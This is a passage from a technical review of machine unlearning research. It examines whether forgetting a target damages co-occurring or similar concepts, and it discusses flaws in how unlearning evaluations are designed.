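| Original training text | Forget text also mentions the town | Forget text states only the target fact |
|---|---|---|
| Town and target together | Both routes can cause damage | Only the learned link can |
| Town and target apart | Only the forget examples can | Neither can |

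Some published experiments have parts of this design. Wu and colleagues changed how facts shared a text during fine-tuning, and Wybitul and colleagues changed the separation inside the model while keeping the text fixed. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trains language models of several sizes from scratch on synthetic biographies, then compares unlearning for people who appear often and people who appear rarely. None of the three varies the co-occurrence rate.

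*Behemoth* (2026) offers a way to build the training data. It samples facts, each with a subject, a relationship and an object, from a distribution the experimenter sets, and turns them into sentences with a fixed grammar. An experimenter could extend such a generator to control which facts appear in the same text. The paper acknowledges that synthetic data can't match the complexity of real language, so a result from these small models would still need to be checked on a large one.

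### Damage that follows visual similarity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGPVT*, give evidence that similarity causes the damage to other concepts. They trained a visual question-answering model to forget Joe Biden, then tested whether it still recognised other figures, including Hello Kitty, Picasso, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi. With both gradient ascent and NPO, recognition was worse for figures whose pictures were closer to Biden's in CLIP's representations.

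But politicians also appear with Biden in photographs and news reports much more often than Hello Kitty does, so co-occurrence would produce a similar pattern. The experiment has no control that separates the two explanations.

The larger tests have the same difficulty, because GPT-4 chose the neighbours by their relationship to the target. It listed Pelosi as Biden's political opponent, although they belong to the same party. The table shows how often three models recognised the neighbours before and after gradient ascent.

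| Target | Neighbours | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Other politicians | 98.5% → 68.5% | 99.5% → 46.1% | not tested |
| Donald Trump | Relatives and other politicians | 93.1% → 18.8% | 91.9% → 86.0% | not tested |
| Schnauzer | Other dog breeds | 82.1% → 63.7% | 72.0% → 63.0% | 98.9% → 48.3% |
| Harry Potter | Hermione, Snape and Quidditch | 97.9% → 24.6% | 84.6% → 58.4% | 76.9% → 38.6% |

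General accuracy fell by less than 4 points in all of these runs, so general damage can't explain most of the losses. The losses also depend on the model. Forgetting Trump lowered scores for his neighbours by 74 points on the smaller LLaVA model but only 6 on the larger one, although their relationships to him were the same. The result of a matched-control test on one model may therefore not hold for another.

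Of all the neighbours, other dog breeds most plainly resemble their target, the schnauzer. Quidditch, a sport, looks nothing like Harry Potter but often appears with him. On the two LLaVA models, accuracy fell much more for Harry Potter's neighbours than for the dog breeds, but on InternVL3 it fell less. The original LLaVA models also recognised schnauzers only 38% of the time, so they had less to unlearn. This comparison therefore doesn't favour either resemblance or co-occurrence as the explanation.

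Li and colleagues' remedy gives more direct evidence. During unlearning, it alters the model's internal representation of the target's pictures by a controlled amount and trains the model to respond to the altered versions as the original model did. It uses no pictures of real neighbours, so any protection must come from closeness to the target. In the Biden test, the full method raised accuracy on the neighbours from 68.5% to 74.9% without weakening forgetting, recovering about a fifth of the 30 points lost. Similarity probably accounts for some of the damage, but the cause of the rest is unclear. Randomly altered pictures of Biden may be poor substitutes for pictures of Pelosi, or co-occurrence may also have contributed.

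A direct test could compare how well a model that has unlearned Biden performs on his wife, who often appears beside him, and on people who resemble him as much as she does but never appear with him. Actors who closely resemble him would be a useful third group, because performance on them should drop most if similarity causes the damage.

### Private records that disappear together

In *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), forgetting also spread between records, but it did not follow the social links between people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on data that included private details from Enron emails. When asked directly, the model gave the correct detail for 14.5% of the records. The researchers then used gradient ascent to unlearn a fifth of the records. Afterwards, the model gave the correct detail for 0.5% of that fifth and 0.4% of the other records, which they had not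 used in the unlearning.

To measure the spread, they calculated how much the log probability of each unused record had fallen. They compared this fall with three measures of closeness to the records used for unlearning:

- Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had almost no correlation with forgetting (−0.05).
- Similarity of internal representations had a correlation of at most 0.36, in the last layer.
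- Gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

Chen and colleagues conclude that shared directions of parameter change drive the spread and social links do not. The first part is close to what calculus predicts. If $L_f$ is the loss on a record used for unlearning and $L_q$ the loss on another record, one small step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the second loss by

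$$\Delta L_q\approx\eta\,\nabla L_q\cdot\nabla L_f$$

They measured this product of gradients. It helps predict which records unlearning will damage, but it doesn't show why the gradients are similar. The reason could be co-occurrence, resemblance or shared wording. The formulas from Dolgova and Stich have the same limitation.

Shared wording is a strong candidate explanation. Every question used the same template to ask for one type of private detail about one named person. On TOFU, where the authors are invented and have no social links, NPO reduced correct answers from 42.5% to about 6%, both for the records it used and for those it didn't. To test this explanation, the researchers could ask about harmless details in the same template and see whether those answers also disappear.

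The lack of correlation with the email network is weak evidence against co-occurrence, because two people who email each other don't necessarily appear in the same training example. If the model learned each address from a separate question and answer, the two people would never appear together in the fine-tuning data. Also, all the records were meant to be forgotten, so the spread did not damage harmless knowledge.

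### Claims from the same scientific paper

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B forget claims from computer science papers. One group of harmless questions covered other content from the same papers, and another covered claims from the most similar paper that each one cites. This allows a rough comparison between the effects of sharing a document with the forgotten claims and of being similar to them.

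They ran NPO and SimNPO without retain training on each model, using two sets of forget questions, for eight runs in total. Accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points on the similar cited papers, but by 2 to 6 points on other content from the same papers as the forget questions. If appearing in the same document were the main cause of damage, accuracy should have fallen more on that other content.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the co-occurrence explanation, but the two groups of questions weren't matched. The questions on cited papers were about claims, like the forget questions, and had a similar mix of formats. About 24% were fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 3% of the questions on the same papers. Their similarity to the forget questions could explain some of the difference. A paper also usually discusses the work it cites, so the cited claims may co-occur with the target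 too. The result does fit Wu and colleagues' finding that sharing a statement matters more than sharing a text.

Paul and colleagues studied a different question in their own analysis of spillover. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, unlearned one set and looked for errors on the other. Papers with errors on both sets tended to have fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that the model stores little-cited work less firmly, so unlearning disturbs it more easily.

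The analysis doesn't establish this, because it counts errors after unlearning without removing those that the original model already made. After OLMo unlearned the first set, exact-match accuracy on the second stayed within a point of its original 89.2% for all three methods in the analysis, so most of those errors probably had nothing to do with unlearning. Spillover was clearer when OLMo unlearned the second set, as one method lowered accuracy on the first from 94.2% to 78.4%. Both sets concern claims that the model should forget, so even a sound result would not measure damage to a co-occurring concept. It is still sensible to match the control on how often it appears in the training data.

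### When the test is at fault

A faulty test can make a concept seem lost when it isn't, or hide a real loss. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in tests of whether a target is gone. The same faults can affect tests of harmless concepts.

A test for unlearned knowledge can itself add information to the model. In one earlier result, a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After further training on five retain examples, it scored 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The recovery may reveal suppressed knowledge, but further training can also teach a model something new. The same uncertainty applies when a developer briefly retrains a model to see whether facts about a cathedral return. Giving the same training to a model that never had those facts would show how much the training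 teaches.

Feng and colleagues argue that prompts can add information too. They overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B to the biology test, used the copy to find an effective string of tokens, and put that string before each question they gave the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the copy, but it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

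They also calculate that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers that an earlier attack recovered. This argument is weak because that attack used fewer than ten questions to find its string, so it had no direct access to the other answers.

The second fault is that results depend on the form of the answer. With an optimised string of this kind, a model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when it chose a letter but 26.3% when it wrote the answer. In another test, NPO seemed to reduce or increase memorisation depending on the format. A developer who tests the co-occurring concept with written answers and its control with multiple choice could therefore find a large excess that unlearning did not cause.

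The third fault is a reliance on *spurious correlations*, by which Feng and colleagues mean regularities inside a benchmark that help a model answer without having learned the relevant facts. They don't mean co-occurring concepts such as nudity and people. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy also improved on questions outside the training set.

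Since the authors are invented, facts about one shouldn't reveal facts about another. Questions about the same author could, so the experiment needs to keep all ten on the same side of the split. The correct options may also share some feature, such as length or style, though this is only a guess. In a test of a co-occurring concept, a shared feature could keep the score high after the model has lost the knowledge. A developer can check for this by giving the questions to a model that never saw the facts, which should do no better than chance.

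Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*) and cover the ways people will use the model (*downstream task awareness*). They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, but the advice is easy to apply to the matched-control test. The developer should use plain questions without worked examples and test all three subjects in the same two formats, one of them with written answers.

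### From an observed pattern to the next check

| Observed pattern | Likeliest cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The co-occurring concept falls much further than its matched control | Co-occurrence | Add more pairs, then compare forget texts with and without the concept |
| The concept and its control fall equally, and closer neighbours fall further | Similarity | Test close lookalikes that never appear with the target |
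| Questions worded like the forget questions fall, whatever their subject | Shared syntax | Ask for the same facts in different wording |
| All three subjects fall by about the same amount | General damage | Repeat with weaker unlearning or more retain training |
| Rarely mentioned concepts fall and common ones don't | Weakly learned facts | Choose controls that appear equally often in the training data |
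| The concept fails only when the question names the target | Disruption by the forgotten term | Run the inserted-term test |
| The loss appears in only one format | Faulty test | Read a sample of answers and run the test on the original model |
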